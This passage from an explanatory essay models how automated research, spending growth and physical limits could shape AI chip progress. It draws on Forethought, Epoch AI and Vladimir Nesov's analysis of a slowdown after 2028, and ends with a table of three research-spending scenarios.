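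Even past the threshold, the time until growth becomes infinite can vary widely. In the version with only chips, it is 1/((a − β) × g), where g is the initial growth rate. If chips are improving 40% a year and β is 0.2, that time is 25 years when AI does 30% of the research (a = 0.3) and about three years when it does all of it (a = 1).

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes another source of delay. It explains that when technology has grown faster than the research behind it, forecasters usually infer that automated research would accelerate into an explosion. For chips, though, the historical data determine only the ratio λ/β, so a λ of 1 with a β of 0.2 fits as well as a λ of 0.25 with a β of 0.05. In the second case, adding many researchers at once helps much less, and full automation takes more than 12 years to produce infinite growth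 instead of three.

### Would automated chip research keep accelerating?

Forethought estimates r for chip research done entirely by AI. It doubles its estimate of 3 for labour alone to about 6, because better chips let companies both run more AI researchers and train more capable ones. It then lowers this to about 4 because the easiest improvements will be gone by then, and slightly further because some experts think current chip technology is close to its limits. Forethought considers the result "comfortably above 1".

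Forethought gives a rough probability of 65% that automated chip research would, by itself, sustain accelerating AI progress. The figure is 50% for software alone, 80% for robots that build chip factories, 75% for software and chip research combined, and 90% for all three. These figures leave out regulation and other human obstacles. Forethought doesn't show how it gets from an r of 4 to 65%, which might seem low for that r, and several of the adjustments are guesses. The doubling from 3 to 6 matters most, and it depends on extra computing power continuing to make AI better at research.

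Chip research is also harder to automate than software research. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) points out that chip engineers often learn from one another in person, so AI companies have little data for training AI to replace them. The tasks also vary more, and engineers have to test many ideas on physical equipment.

A silicon wafer spends roughly three months in a leading-edge factory, so engineers can run about four experiments a year if each depends on the result of the last, however many AI researchers are waiting. Simulation and tests of single manufacturing steps can help, but a new process has to work as a whole before anyone can sell chips made with it.

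Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that bringing new technology into existing factories would take months, and that making as many AI chips as already exist would take about a year. They accept that new lithography machines and basic materials research take longer, but expect AI to shorten those delays. They also think the slowest work contributes only a small part of progress, which the history of chips partly supports. Nvidia's gains since 2022 did not need a smaller process, so automated design could bring quick results, but slow work by equipment makers caused most of the speed-up of the 1990s.

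Physical limits could also stop the acceleration. The same three researchers estimate that chips could become about 100 times better within the current paradigm. A total gain of about a millionfold might be possible near Landauer's limit, the minimum energy an ordinary computer must use to erase one bit. At 49% a year, chips would reach the hundredfold gain in less than 12 years, or sooner if progress accelerates. These limits apply to energy per operation, so cheaper manufacturing could still lower chip prices, but electricity would then make up a growing share of the cost of computing.

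These forecasts rely on a weak estimate of β. Estimates of r from long-run records range from about 3 to 7, well above the threshold of 1, but the records don't establish how much of the progress research caused. They also cover only human researchers who used a growing number of laboratories and machines. Nobody has observed a hundredfold increase in researchers while the number of machines stayed the same.

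### What if spending stops growing?

*Slowdown After 2028* (2025), by Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, compares the system that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with a site in Abilene, Texas. The GPT-4 system had about 24,000 Nvidia A100s, and the Abilene site was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026. That is a 160-fold increase in speed in four years, or 3.55× a year. Price-performance was growing only about 1.4× a year, so most of the increase came from spending.

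The Abilene computers cost $22–28 billion. If costs keep growing at the same pace, the largest training system will cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov finds barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which nobody would pay unless AI had become far more useful. After that, the largest systems could grow only as fast as price-performance improves. Nesov calculates that they will become about 2,000 times as fast between 2022 and 2028, and that the next 2,000-fold increase will take 22 years, until about 2050.

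One reader of the post objected, expecting unusually large gains in price-performance before 2030 because research spending would rise and Nvidia's profit margins would shrink. Nesov replied that even removing every avoidable margin would cut the cost of a training system by at most 60%, which equals less than three years of progress at 1.4× a year. Another reader, counting chips instead of dollars, calculated that if manufacturers kept making 30% more chips each year and the chips improved 20% a year, computing power would grow 1.56× a year and the second 2,000-fold increase would take about 17 years.

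A third objection concerned Nesov's assumption that price-performance would keep growing 1.4× a year after spending stopped growing. If chip companies' sales stop growing, their research budgets probably will too, and the reader who raised this thought hardware progress could fall almost to zero. Nesov agreed that the slowdown would then be deeper, and defended 1.4× mainly as a starting point based on a long-lived trend. The discussion also included reasons to expect a milder slowdown. AI spending might still rise slowly as more people adopted AI, phone buyers would keep paying for new chip manufacturing processes, and research from the 2020s would still be reaching products in the 2030s.

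The research production function supports the objection but does not imply a fall to zero. If β is 0.2 and research stays constant, chips would improve roughly a hundredfold between 2028 and 2050, compared with nearly 2,000-fold under Nesov's assumption. A 2,000-fold gain would take about 53 years.

A company can also increase its research spending while its sales stay constant. Nvidia spent 27% of its revenue on research in fiscal 2023 and only 7% in mid-2026. If its revenue stopped growing, it could increase research spending by 7% a year for almost 20 years before that share returned to 27%. Shareholders might not allow that, especially if margins were also falling, but the company has more room to increase research spending than the objection implies.

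More recently, *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* described a similar slowdown in the growth of AI models. Very roughly, hardware made it possible to use models with 2 trillion weights in 2025 and 20 trillion in 2026, and should allow 200 trillion in 2028 and 2,000 trillion in 2032, so each tenfold increase takes twice as long as the one before. On this view, the year to September 2026 was probably the fastest there will ever be for language models.

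### Three scenarios for the next ten years

The production function can also show how much a boom or a plateau in research would matter. The table below assumes that research has grown 7% a year for a long time and chips are improving 35% a year, roughly the rates from 1971 to 2014. Research then follows one of three paths. All growth rates are continuously compounded, λ is 1, and there is no delay between research and sale. The third column applies *GATE*'s formula for physical limits, assuming the best possible chips are 100 times better than today's.

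| Research over ten years | Chip quality after ten years, β = 0.2 | β = 0.2, with a limit of 100× | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 7% a year | 33× | 13× | 6× |
| Grows 40% a year for four years, then stays flat | 760× | 47× | 15× |
| Stays flat throughout | 14× | 8× | 4.5× |

If β is 0.2, the boom makes chips 23 times as good as steady growth would, but only about 2.4 times as good if β is 1, although companies do the same amount of research at either value of β. A hundredfold limit also removes most of the boom's benefit, so a forecaster who is confident about β can still be badly wrong about hardware.

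Raising or cutting research spending affects progress more when β is low. After ten years, flat spending leaves chips 57% worse than steadily growing spending does if β is 0.2, and 26% worse if β is 1. But progress under flat spending also slows more gradually when β is low. With no limit on chip improvement, chips still improve 21% a year at the end of the decade if β is 0.2, compared with 8% if β is 1.

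When β is 0.2 and physical limits are far away, the effects of the boom last for years. After research stops growing in year four, chip progress slows from 102% a year to 46% in year ten. It stays above the original 35% for more than nine years after the plateau begins, because research continues at almost five times its old level.

Delays would spread the effects out further, so buyers would be slow to notice either a boom or a flattening in research. If research took three years to reach products, chips on sale would improve about 430-fold over the decade in the boom and 21-fold with flat research, again with β at 0.2 and no limit.

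Research growth of 40% a year is well above what the industry has achieved so far. Nvidia raised its research spending by about that much in fiscal 2026. But the combined research spending of Nvidia, Intel and four other large companies, adjusted for higher pay, grew only about 7% a year from 2022 to 2025, the same rate as in the steady scenario.
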